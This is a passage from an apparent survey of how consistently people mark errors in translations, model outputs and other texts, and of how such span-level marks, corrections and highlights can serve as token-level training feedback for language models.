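Annotators were more consistent about which segments contained errors. When they returned to a segment in which they had marked an error, they marked some error there again 62% of the time under MQM and 70% under ESA. For major errors the figures were 82% and 83%.

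Kocmi and colleagues also planted obvious errors by replacing part of a translation with random words, so that a sentence about postponing a meeting might end in "squirrels tense". MQM annotators marked the planted words 76% of the time and ESA annotators only 56%. Yet the ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the intact one in 86% of cases. Many of them had evidently noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking the words. This is fine for evaluating translation quality, but it would leave a token-level training set without labels for some of the most obvious errors.

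Speed may explain some of this. Annotators spent a median of 38 seconds per paragraph with MQM and 29 with ESA. Averaging each annotator's median gives 49 and 34 seconds.

### Why the rankings still came out right

With 13 translations of each text, there are 78 pairs of systems to rank. Under either protocol, the new annotators ranked 74 of these pairs (94.9%) in the same order as WMT's annotators had. The MQM ranking comes entirely from the error marks, although annotators reproduced less than a third of them.

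The explanation is averaging. Suppose one system is better than another by an average of 1 point per segment, but the difference measured on a single segment varies with a standard deviation of 7 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the better system will score higher on a single segment 56% of the time, barely above chance. Averaged over about 156 segments, the number Kocmi and colleagues compared for each system, it will score higher 96% of the time. In their data, 60 segments per system were enough for WMT's marks to reach 95% agreement with the ranking from the full set.

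ESA's 94.9% depends on the 0-to-100 scores. A ranking computed from the ESA spans alone matched the reference less well, as one would expect if annotators recorded some of what they noticed only in the score.

### Missed errors or different opinions?

Two people's marks can differ because they disagree about what counts as an error, or because each overlooked things the other saw. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *MQM Re-Annotation* by having annotators review finished marks. The annotators were professional translators who regularly do MQM work, and the texts were news from the 2023 campaign, translated from Chinese to English and from English to German.

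Three raters first marked each translation independently. Agreement between them, measured by character F1 with half credit for differing severities, was between 0.31 and 0.35. Each set of marks then went either back to the rater who had made it or to another rater, who could delete, change or add marks. Raters also reviewed marks from two automatic systems, as other researchers have tried with ESA. The raters did not know where the marks they reviewed came from.

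The table gives the results as percentages of the marks that the reviewer started with, for Chinese-English and then English-German.

| Origin of the marks | Kept as they were | Changed | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater | 81 / 83 | 8 / 6 | 11 / 10 | 30 / 41 |
| Another rater | 62 / 67 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 21 | 59 / 55 |
| An automatic system | 48 / 48 | 23 / 28 | 29 / 25 | 174 / 202 |

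Raters reviewing their own work added three to four times as many marks as they deleted. They rarely changed their minds about an error they had marked, but they found many they had missed. They were more critical when reviewing another person's marks, though they still kept most of them and added more than they deleted. Riley and colleagues conclude that a review helps mainly by finding missed errors.

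A rough calculation supports them. If all raters would accept the same errors once pointed out, but each rater notices any given error with probability d, then two raters will share a fraction d² of the errors while each marks a fraction d. Their F1 is then 2d² / 2d = d, so an F1 of about one third would mean that each rater found about a third of the errors. A reviewer working from someone else's marks should then increase the number of marks by 1 − d, or 67%. The raters added 55 to 59%, which is fairly close given that F1 counts characters and the additions count marks. Under the same assumptions, reviewers would delete nothing, but the raters deleted 21 to 25% of other people's marks, so they also disagreed about what counts as an error in some cases.

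To test whether reviewers accept whatever they see, Riley and colleagues took one document in each language pair and added false major errors of one or two tokens where none of the three raters had marked anything. Reviewers kept 13% of these unchanged in Chinese-English and 25% in English-German. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, because a few raters accepted many of the false errors, including one who kept 79%.

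Reviewers kept 75 to 79% of other raters' marks and 18 to 29% of the planted ones, counting marks they changed. If they kept other raters' mistaken marks as often as planted ones, they actually agreed with about 70% of other raters' marks. The real figure could be lower, because a random span labeled as a major error is easier to reject than another rater's debatable complaint about style.

Review made the marks more consistent. Character F1 rose to between 0.36 and 0.39 when both sets of marks had been reviewed and no rater had contributed to both. That is a small gain for twice the labor, and most of the disagreement remains. Starting from automatic marks also brought raters closer to the reviewed human marks in nearly every comparison, and took 2 to 12% less time than marking from scratch.

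Popov and colleagues provide further evidence of missed errors. They collected new marks on English-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign, in which annotators using the ESA protocol had found 0.65 errors per segment. The researchers' own evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English, used the same protocol and found 3.34. They took a median of 2.5 minutes per segment, compared with the 34 seconds reported for WMT. A group of 13 professional translators, using a new protocol with five severity levels, took 6.3 minutes and found 4.66 errors per segment.

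Popov and colleagues argue that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol. But their ESA evaluators also saw eight translations of each segment together, which could have helped them spot errors. Even with careful work, the two new groups often disagreed about what to mark. The evaluators' marks covered 52% of the professional translators' marks, and the translators' covered 65% of the evaluators'.

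All three groups scored Llama3-70B lowest on the 0-to-100 scale. But when the researchers ranked the systems by weighted error counts, WMT's marks put the human translation first, the evaluators' put Claude 3.5 first, and the professional translators' put a system called Dubformer first. Averaging over more segments reduces random variation but not a consistent difference in what annotators notice or how heavily they weigh it. Awkward phrasing is a likely source of such a difference, since the professional translators rated the human translation best for fluency but only third for accuracy.

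### Results from the newest campaigns

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured agreement between people on the 2023 MQM data and on WMT's 2025 data. Professional annotators in the 2025 campaign used ESA for all but two language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

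Character F1 between people was 0.43 in both sets. That is higher than Riley and colleagues found in news from 2023, partly because Almaghout and colleagues gave full credit even when the severities differed. They also cite 0.47 from the 2025 campaign's own analysis. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.46 for human annotators on the English-Russian marks collected by Popov and colleagues, calculated over whole spans instead of characters.

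Translators agreed more on major errors than on minor ones. When the severities had to match, F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor errors in the 2023 data, and 0.32 and 0.23 in the 2025 data. They also agreed more on mistranslations (0.37 in 2023) than on grammar errors and awkward phrasing (both just under 0.2). In the 2023 data, they rarely agreed on which segments had no errors (F1 of 0.10), but many of these segments were several sentences long, and a single minor error marked by one annotator was enough to cause a mismatch.

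For the 0-to-100 scores in the 2025 data, Krippendorff's alpha was below the usual threshold of 0.667 in nearly every language pair and type of text. The exception was Egyptian Arabic, where it was over 0.90. About 60% of the Egyptian Arabic translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the guidelines required a score of zero for any translation in the wrong variety. Annotators agreed so closely because the error was obvious, affected the whole text, and was covered by an explicit rule. Almaghout and colleagues caution that the usual threshold may be unrealistic for a task this subjective.

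A few projects have reached much better agreement on spans. *LQM* (2026), which introduces a variant of MQM, reports a character F1 of 0.76 on 377 translations that two people had marked. Counting any overlap as a match gives 0.82, but requiring identical boundaries gives only 0.44. Cohen's kappa on the overlapping spans was 0.68 for the broad error category and 0.43 for severity. So annotators can agree fairly well on where the errors are but still disagree on their exact boundaries and severity.

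Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, also got somewhat higher agreement between annotators than earlier WMT campaigns. They trained their annotators over two rounds of practice and feedback. Across eight sets of translations, the average alpha for spans was 0.57 and the average kappa for segments was 0.35. For WMT's English-German data from 2020 and 2021, they calculated alphas of 0.46 and 0.50 and kappas of 0.21 and 0.23. In a later round, new experts saw and corrected the first annotators' marks, so some of the improvement may come from people accepting existing marks.

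For its latest campaign, WMT (2026) planned a contrastive evaluation, in which annotators compare translations as they work. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind. Annotators see several translations of a document on one screen, mark the errors in each, and score each one in steps of 5 points, using a description of what each score range means. This may make annotators more consistent, since Almaghout and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. WMT also uses the new marks as the correct answers in its competition for automatic error detectors.

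*In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked spans in the 2026 human evaluation, where 19.2% of the combinations of a segment and a system have more than one set of marks. It averages these sets instead of comparing them, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the method of averaging. The paper's own submission came thirteenth of 44 systems when every segment counted equally, and twentieth when every document did.

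About an eighth of the spans in the 2026 data are insertion markers, which show a place in the translation but don't cover any characters. To turn them into token labels, a developer would have to decide which neighboring token, if any, to mark as wrong.

### From ranking to training

A ranking combines thousands of marks into one number per system, but a training example is a single mark on particular words in a particular context. The evidence from translation suggests that another annotator, or the same one two months later, would often not have made that mark.

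Training also averages over annotations, because similar mistakes recur. Take the model that writes "Canada" after "Paris, the capital of" 5% of the time and "France" otherwise, and suppose annotators mark the error only a third of the time. If a developer gives every marked token −1 and every unmarked one +1, "Canada" gets an average label of 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3, while "France" gets +1. Training to convergence on one large batch of these samples makes each token's probability proportional to its frequency times its average label, so "Canada" falls from 5% to about 1.7% even though its average label is positive. With complete marks it would fall to zero. Random omissions therefore make the correction smaller but don't reverse it, as long as annotators mark the error more often than they mark the correct word.

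This works only for mistakes that occur many times in similar contexts. An odd phrase in one sentence may be read only once, by one annotator, and if that person misses it, a rule that treats unmarked text as good will reinforce it. A safer rule would train only on marked tokens, because marks are more reliable than their absence. In Riley and colleagues' study, reviewers deleted at most a quarter of another rater's marks but added more than half as many new ones.

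Loose boundaries can also penalize text that isn't wrong. Ben's 20-character mark in the first example would lower the probability of ten characters that Anna thought were fine. If annotators usually include the words next to an error, the model will learn to avoid those words too. Such problems may already affect automatic error detectors. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that a detector trained on human labels alone barely improved on the baseline, and suggests inconsistent annotation as a possible cause.

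Judgments of whole translations can be just as unreliable when the candidates are close in quality. Before their main study, Yan and colleagues asked six experts to choose between GPT-4's translation and a professional's for 40 source texts. On average, two experts picked the same translation about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

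## Agreement on errors in other kinds of text

Professional translators often mark different errors in the same text, largely because each overlooks errors that the others notice. Studies of other kinds of text show whether this happens only in translation. They range from studies of English grammar, where a textbook can usually resolve disagreements, to studies of propaganda, where readers may not even agree that there is anything to mark.

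### Errors that someone has already found

Mistakes in learners' English are among the most objective kinds of error in text. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which two annotators with English teaching experience labeled 456 mistakes in batches of 114, 114 and 228. For each mistake they chose one of 81 error types and highlighted the words that a teacher's comment should cover. Between batches they discussed their disagreements and updated the guidelines.

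Krippendorff's alpha for the error type rose from 0.60 in the first batch to 0.68 in the second and 0.79 in the third. Agreement on the highlights improved even more. The two annotators highlighted exactly the same words in 18% of cases in the first batch, 52% in the second and 54% in the third, and token F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.70 to 0.78. The jump between the first two batches followed a major rewrite of the guidelines on highlighting. The guidelines include a rule that an annotator is unlikely to guess but can easily follow. In "We put down the fire", only "down" is wrong, but the guidelines recommend highlighting "put down" because the comment will be about the phrasal verb.

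These results are close to a best case. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, so they were refining rules they knew well. The pilot doesn't show whether a newcomer could reach the same agreement from the written guidelines alone. The mistakes also came from a corpus that included the corrections, so the annotators didn't have to find them. Even then, they disagreed about which examples to reject as unsuitable, though alpha rose from 0.37 to 0.65.

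*HalluVerse25* (2025) has a similar design. Two native speakers of each language saw a sentence next to an edited version and labeled the type of false content the edit had introduced, if any. After a 45-minute training session, Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish. People can evidently classify an error quite reliably once they know where it is, but token-level feedback also requires them to find it.

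### Statements that the source doesn't support

Finding errors should be easiest when annotators can check a text against a source. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses from six language models that were asked to answer questions, summarize news or describe businesses using only the material supplied. Annotators marked hallucinations, which are statements that contradict the material or have no basis in it. Two people labeled each response independently, and a third review followed if their marks differed considerably.

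The two annotators were consistent on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Neither figure is corrected for chance. In the finished dataset, 43% of responses contain a hallucination, so the agreement on responses corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83, which is high. Annotators saw all six responses to the same input on one page, which may have helped them spot differences.

Agreement was much lower in a study of texts generated from data such as weather measurements and phone specifications. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) had three researchers from the project mark the errors in 240 texts that four systems wrote from the same 60 inputs. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the labels on individual tokens, for the number of errors in each text, and for each system's average number of errors.

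| Type of error | Tokens | Texts | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable from the data | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

As in translation, the individual marks are unreliable, but averaging them still gives a reliable comparison of systems. The comparison is easier because the systems differed so much, with averages from 0.22 to 4.47 errors per text depending on the system and the subject.

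Song and colleagues attribute the low token-level agreement to the subjective "misleading" category and to unclear boundaries, such as whether to mark "5000 mAh" or "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". Their breakdown suggests this explanation is incomplete. Incorrect facts alone have a token-level alpha of 0.37, so dropping the "misleading" category would hardly raise agreement. Boundaries matter little when only counting the errors in a text, yet alpha for the number of incorrect facts is only 0.55. The annotators must also have found different errors, or disagreed about what was wrong.

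Annotators seem to agree even less on errors in descriptions of images. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) introduces SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 items in four languages. Three annotators independently marked the hallucinations in each item. According to *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), 80 to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of the three. If the three marked equal amounts of text, the character F1 between two of them was between about 0.12 and 0.43, depending on how much of the rest all three marked.

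*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the dataset in which a model describes a protest banner and mentions "mathematical symbols such as a fraction and an equation with a negative sign". Two annotators marked this whole phrase, and one of them also included the word before it. In another category, a single annotator marked just "a fraction and" and "with a negative sign". All three annotators marked the word "smiley" in a later sentence, with identical boundaries.

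SHEEP also contains 1,600 items in which people deliberately wrote false statements, and annotators agreed more on these than on the models' output. Studies that plant errors in a text therefore probably overstate how well people agree on models' errors.

Vázquez and colleagues used the dataset for a contest in automatic hallucination detection, the successor to Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest on answers to questions in several languages. Detectors had to predict the share of the three annotators who had marked each character. A developer could use these shares as graded token labels, so that a word marked by all three annotators would count for more than a word marked by one.

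### Faults in scholarly writing

Some faults in a text can't be checked against a source. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, studied the passages of academic papers that discuss earlier research. Four annotators with computer science backgrounds looked for badly formatted citations, claims without a citation, unclear connections between the cited works, and passages that summarize earlier work without relating it to the paper's own argument.

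After a pilot round to refine the guidelines, all four annotators marked the same ten documents. The average pairwise token-level kappa was 0.83 for citation format, 0.43 for missing synthesis, 0.40 for unsupported claims and 0.33 for unclear connections. This is roughly the expected order, from the most mechanical fault to the least. But the F1 for matching whole spans was highest for unclear connections (0.69) and only 0.49 for citation format.

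Ten documents are too few to show which order is right. The full dataset has 42 unclear connections in 137 documents, so ten documents would contain about three.

Two of the disagreements that Al Sikaiti and Kochmar print are more informative than the averages. In one, a paper mentions the language model "multilingual BERT" without citing its source. Three annotators marked the name and the fourth marked nothing, probably by oversight.

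The other passage is a 21-word sentence that begins "In contrast to most prior work" but doesn't cite any. All four annotators noticed the missing citation. Two marked the six opening words and two marked the whole sentence, so the short mark covers 29% of the long one. When Al Sikaiti and Kochmar score automatic detectors, they count two spans as a match only if the overlap is at least half of the text the spans cover together. By that standard, the two pairs of annotators disagreed with each other, although all four had made the same criticism.

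### Language models as annotators

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with people on three tasks. In the first, the models and crowdworkers marked errors in 1,200 texts generated from data. The translation task used 2,854 outputs that professional translators had already marked for WMT with the ESA protocol. The third task used 100 news articles in which experts had marked 18 propaganda techniques, such as loaded language and appeals to fear.

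The table gives the range across the six models. Gamma is a measure related to Krippendorff's alpha that pairs the two annotators' spans and then penalizes differences in position and category. A perfect match scores 1.

| Task | Models and people: F1, same category required | F1, any category | Gamma | People with each other: gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from data | 0.18–0.33 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.11–0.27 | 0.40 |
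| Translation | 0.16–0.26 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.01–0.13 | none given |
| Propaganda | 0.05–0.14 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.31 |

The human agreement figure for text generated from data comes from the researchers, who all annotated the same 12 texts. The crowdworkers agreed with each other less, and the best models mostly matched or exceeded the crowdworkers' level of agreement. The figure for propaganda comes from experts before they discussed their differences. Even these experts agreed less than the researchers did on factual and stylistic errors, but the propaganda task also had 18 categories instead of six, which leaves more room for disagreement.

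Part of the gap between models and people comes from the models marking errors in more of the translations. The translators found no errors in 66% of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found none in 50%, and Llama 3.3 found none in only 6%.

Kasner and colleagues then checked whether the marks were right. Of 108 marks by crowdworkers on texts from data, they judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect. Another 17 pointed to a real problem but gave it the wrong category, and 7 were undecidable. The models did about as well on this task, with 52 of 108 correct and 26 incorrect. The crowdworkers had passed a test that only 50 of 230 applicants passed, so filtering for skill did not prevent many false marks. (The researchers did not double-check these judgments, and some could be wrong too.)

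They also found that the models' correct marks often didn't match the human ones. Only 24% of the characters in these marks overlapped with a human mark of the same category, and 51% with a human mark of any category. A developer who treated the human marks as ground truth would penalize a model for finding real errors that people had missed.

The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models, like people, agree more on systems' averages than on individual tokens. When Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, the two models' correlation was 0.58 for tokens and 0.96 for systems' averages. GPT-5.1's averages also correlated above 0.90 with the human annotators'. But in the 48 weather forecasts from the human evaluation, GPT-5.1 marked 7 misleading spans and Gemini marked 57, so models, like people, can have very different thresholds for marking a span as misleading.

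In scholarly writing, GPT-5, given no examples, had a kappa of 0.27 with the human labels on citation format and 0.09 on missing synthesis, far below the agreement between people. But Kasner and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $500 to annotate 1,000 texts, while the same work cost $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two annotators can see the same fault and mark different words. Better guidelines help most with this kind of disagreement, as the rewrite by Coyne and colleagues suggests, because boundaries are partly a matter of convention. Kasner and colleagues asked for the longest continuous span, so that annotators would mark a whole fact rather than a single word. For a very similar task, Song and colleagues asked for a minimal span. Either rule can produce agreement, but a minimal span is better for training because it penalizes fewer correct words.

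Expert annotators also disagree. In *MockConf* (Javorský, Bojar and Yvon, 2025), professional translators divided transcripts of simultaneous interpreting into spans and labeled each one as, for example, a translation, a paraphrase or an addition. When two of them annotated the same recording, kappa was 0.56 to 0.57 for the boundaries and 0.25 to 0.41 for the labels. Another translator's spans were nearly twice as long as those of colleagues, but this translator worked only on the Spanish recordings, which could partly explain the difference.

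Agreement on a span also doesn't guarantee good token labels. According to the source in an example from Niu and colleagues, 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and give the best pictures between 24 and 30. The model recommends an appointment between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The annotated span includes the numbers, but they were correct when the model wrote them. Only the last few words made the statement false. Training on this annotation would lower the probability of the correct numbers.

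If developers fix the units in advance, annotators don't have to decide where each error starts and ends. Annotators might label whole sentences or, as in the benchmark ProcessBench, identify the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The label then doesn't show which words in the sentence or step are wrong.

**Thresholds.** Annotators may notice the same words but disagree about whether they are bad enough to mark. Guidelines can settle this if they cover the disputed cases in advance. Niu and colleagues counted details that weren't in the source as hallucinations even if they might be true, but gave such details an extra tag so that users of the data could decide otherwise. In SHEEP, by contrast, *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* found inconsistent marks on general knowledge that was correct but hard to verify.

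Defining an error doesn't always make annotators agree on it. Song and colleagues defined "misleading", gave an example ("used to be" said of a living actor), and used specialist annotators, but agreement was no better than chance. More annotators wouldn't resolve such a disagreement either, although they would show what share of readers object.

**Omissions.** No guideline can ensure that a reader notices an error. Adding annotators can help, depending on how a developer combines their marks. Suppose each annotator finds a third of the errors, independently of the others. Three annotators will find 1 − (2/3)³ = 70% of them, and five will find 87%. A majority vote removes false marks, but if the developer keeps only the errors that at least two of three annotators marked, just 26% of the errors remain, fewer than one annotator would find alone.

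*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) shows the benefit of a second annotator when everyone has to label every sentence. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and labels on which two of them agreed were 89% accurate. If their mistakes were independent, the agreed labels would be 92% accurate with two possible labels and more accurate with more, so the annotators seem to have shared some mistakes. With two labels and independent mistakes, they would agree on only about 65% of sentences, and someone would have to settle the rest.

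Expertise may also reduce omissions. The professional translators who worked with Popov and colleagues marked more errors than the other groups, but they spent much longer on each segment.

Some disagreements come from taste and remain after both people have seen the same words and understood the guidelines. Guidelines can suppress these differences by prescribing one preference, but the labels then represent the taste of whoever wrote the guidelines. With more annotators, researchers can measure the disagreement or train a model for one group of readers. There is little reason to expect experts to converge. The propaganda annotators' gamma of 0.31 is consistent with this but isn't direct evidence, because gamma also falls when annotators disagree about boundaries or thresholds, or overlook passages. All of these studies asked annotators to find faults of some kind, so they show less about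 taste than a study that asked people which passages they like in a chatbot's answer.

### Would annotators accept each other's marks?

Most agreement figures don't distinguish an error that an annotator would reject from one that the annotator never noticed. Riley and colleagues separated the two for translation through a review of finished marks, and their design would also work for other kinds of text with a few additions.

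Several annotators would mark the same texts independently. The researchers would then show each mark that only one person had made to the other annotators, without saying where it came from. Each reviewer would accept the criticism, accept it but change the boundaries, call it too minor to matter, or reject it. From the share of each answer, the researchers could directly estimate how much disagreement comes from omissions, boundaries, thresholds and taste, respectively.

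As Riley and colleagues did, the researchers should also include false marks, ideally as plausible as the real ones, and some of the reviewer's own earlier marks. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of other people's marks, 20% of the false ones and 90% of their own. If x is the share of other people's marks with which they really agree, then

0.80 = 0.90x + 0.20(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.86. An annotator could agree with 86% of a colleague's marks in this sense even if the two had marked few of the same words.

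Kasner and colleagues' review of crowdworkers' marks is a partial version of this test. They accepted 45% of the marks outright, or 65% counting those that were partly correct or in the wrong category. But the reviewers were the researchers who had written the guidelines rather than fellow annotators, and they reviewed no false marks for comparison.

If annotators turn out to accept most of each other's marks, a developer can pool the marks of several people and treat unmarked words as unknown. If they reject many, pooling would train the model on contradictory labels, and the developer would have to choose whose judgment to follow.

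## Interfaces for marking, correcting and steering text

The task annotators do in the interface also affects how well they agree and how much their labels cost. Someone who notices that a model has written "Paris, the capital of Canada" can record the error in several ways, and each gives the developer different information.

| Task | What the annotator does | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
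| Mark errors | Highlights "Canada" | This token is bad here |
| Mark with reasons | Highlights "Canada" and ticks "factually wrong" | The token is bad, and why |
| Correct | Replaces "Canada" with "France" | Which token is bad and which should replace it |
| Review a machine's marks | Keeps, changes or deletes them, and adds others | Which tokens are bad, starting from the machine's opinion |
| Mark side by side | Highlights "Canada" next to a second text that has "France" | Which token is bad and which text is better |
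| Steer | Picks "France" when the model proposes "Canada" | Which of the proposed tokens is best at this point |

### Marking or correcting

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) is an early comparison of marking and correcting. Ten students, most of them training as translators or interpreters, worked on English-to-German machine translations of TED talks. In one mode they marked errors by clicking on words or dragging the mouse across them. In another they edited the translation until it was right, and in a third they chose between marking and correcting for each sentence.

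Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths, the estimated gap was 42 seconds, which suggests roughly 10 seconds for marking and 50 for correcting. Correcting took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. The paper's claim that marking saves "several orders of magnitude" of effort exceeds the measured savings, which were a factor of 5 in time and 20 in actions. Everyone did the corrections first, so practice may explain a little of the difference in speed.

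Annotators were less consistent when marking than when correcting. The researchers measured consistency using the share of words in each sentence that an annotator marked or changed. Krippendorff's alpha for this share was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections. When annotators saw the same sentences again, their average agreement with themselves was 0.52 for marks and 0.82 for corrections. These figures don't show whether annotators chose the same words.

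Annotators left only 3 of 1,035 sentences unchanged when correcting, but found nothing to mark in 273 of 1,042 (26%). One annotator fixed a wrong adjective but also needlessly replaced "Es war" ("it was") with the wordier "Es handelte sich um". Annotators also missed errors that didn't disturb the flow of the sentence. For example, the translation system had changed the program name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the annotator didn't fix it. Likelihood training on these corrections would teach the model both the needless rewording and the wrong name.

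Marking has the opposite limitation, because annotators could not use it to record missing words or bad word order. When they could choose between marking and correcting, they marked 62% of sentences and typically switched to correcting when a translation needed insertions or reordering. Yet 60% of them said afterward that they generally preferred correcting, even though marking was faster and so paid more per hour.

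The researchers then fine-tuned the translation model on each kind of feedback. For the marks, they multiplied the log-probability of each unmarked token by 0.5 and that of each marked token by −0.5. Training on either all the marks or all the corrections raised the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, from 23.9 to 24.6. A fifth of the corrections took about as long to collect as all the marks but raised BLEU only to 24.1, so in this experiment marking improved the score more than correcting did for the same annotation time.

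The positions of the marks hardly mattered, however. When the researchers gave every token in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked, the model still scored 24.5. Most of the benefit apparently came from knowing how bad each sentence was, which an annotator could have given as a single rating. The gains were also small. Three bilingual raters compared the new translations with the original model's. They judged 64% at least as good after training on marks and 65% after training on corrections.

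People often correct the output of a writing or coding assistant without being asked. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can use each correction in three ways. The edited text can serve as an example for likelihood training, the edited and original texts can form a preference pair, and reinforcement learning can train the model to reduce the amount of editing needed. If users fix only the worst faults, the edited text may still be a poor example to imitate, but the preference pair is valid because the edited text is better than the original.

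Misra and colleagues trained separate models on these signals and had an algorithm choose among them based on how much editing their output needed. In two writing tasks with simulated users, this did better than relying on one kind of signal. Real users cost the developer nothing and have no reason to change text that already suits them, unlike Kreutzer's annotators, who were asked to make corrections.

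### Highlights with reasons

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators what they liked as well as what they disliked. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant and other reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then used the source document to write two answers to each question.

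Four annotators read the question and both answers and highlighted passages they liked or disliked. After each highlight, they ticked their reasons on a list of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as wordiness, a factual error or a misreading of the question. The researchers had drawn up the list from a pilot study with three other people. Finally, the annotators chose the better answer and briefly explained why.

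On average they highlighted 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. The 1,448 highlights contain about 115,000 words, or about 80 each, so they are closer to judgments of sentences and paragraphs than to token labels.

Annotating a pair in this way took 455 seconds, compared with 419 for choosing the better answer alone. The extra 36 seconds seems too short for about ten highlights and forty ticked reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two long answers already requires people to work out what is good and bad about them, so writing this down adds little time. In the experiment with TED talks, by contrast, annotators read only one sentence at a time and spent most of their correction time editing. Marking therefore adds little time when annotators have to read carefully anyway, but it would add much more to a quick thumbs-up.

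All four annotators labeled the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.47, but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. The researchers don't think this shows real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault and an annotator might well have accepted the others' marks. That is plausible, and exact matching is a strict test for 80-word passages, but the researchers didn't check their explanation by asking the annotators to review each other's marks.

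They also trained on rewrites guided by the highlights, not on the highlights themselves. They gave Llama its original answer with one annotator's highlights and reasons, told it to fix one disliked passage at a time from left to right, and let it change the surrounding text where necessary. This produced 1,303 rewriting steps from 277 answers. Each step became a preference pair, with the new version preferred to the one before it.

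To compare training methods, four people judged 263 pairs of answers to 40 new questions. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. They also had a judge based on GPT-4 compare answers to 138 questions. The intervals in the table are for each model's difference from the top one in the human ratings.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference | Elo, automatic judge |
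|---|---|---|---|
| All rewriting steps (1,303 pairs) | 1634 | – | 1629 |
| A sample of rewriting steps (277 pairs) | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Original answer and first rewriting step | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| None (original Llama) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites only, with likelihood training | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |

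The lead of 169 points over ordinary preference pairs means people should prefer the top model's answer about 73% of the time. But the interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81%, so the human ratings barely rule out a tie. The gap was larger in the automatic judge's ratings. Neither the human nor the automatic ratings clearly separated the top three models, and using all the steps instead of a sample made little difference. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their procedure yields preference pairs more than nine times as fast as ordinary comparison, but the extra pairs evidently contained little new information, and they warn against simply counting pairs.

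Likelihood training on the final rewrites did not improve the model. The same rewrites were far more useful when DPO-like training contrasted them with the answers they replaced. This supports the view that people's judgments help most when the model learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate, although 277 examples are few for likelihood training.

The experiment did not include a model trained on rewrites that Llama made without human highlights. Llama might have improved its answers nearly as much if the researchers had just told it to revise them, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the highlights rather than the rewriting itself. The comparison with ordinary pairs is also slightly uneven, because the model trained on them started from the original Llama, while the other preference-trained models started from the version already fine-tuned on the final rewrites.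 This probably matters less, since the fine-tuning alone had no visible effect.

Ordinary DPO sometimes made the model degenerate completely when it trained on the small rewriting steps, where the two texts are mostly identical. The researchers tried four losses for each kind of data and kept the best, which for the rewrites was a variant designed for pairs of very similar texts.

### Starting from a machine's marks

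Annotators spend much of their time looking for errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark likely errors first. Professional translators then deleted, moved or added marks and scored each translation, as in the ESA protocol. The texts were English-German translations from WMT's 2023 campaign.

This took 52 seconds per segment, compared with 58 without GPT-4's marks. The time per marked error fell much more, from 71 seconds to 31, but this is a misleading measure of human effort because most of the saving came from errors GPT-4 had already marked. GPT-4 alone had marked 1.51 errors per segment, and the assisted translators ended up with 1.63, compared with 0.45 without assistance.

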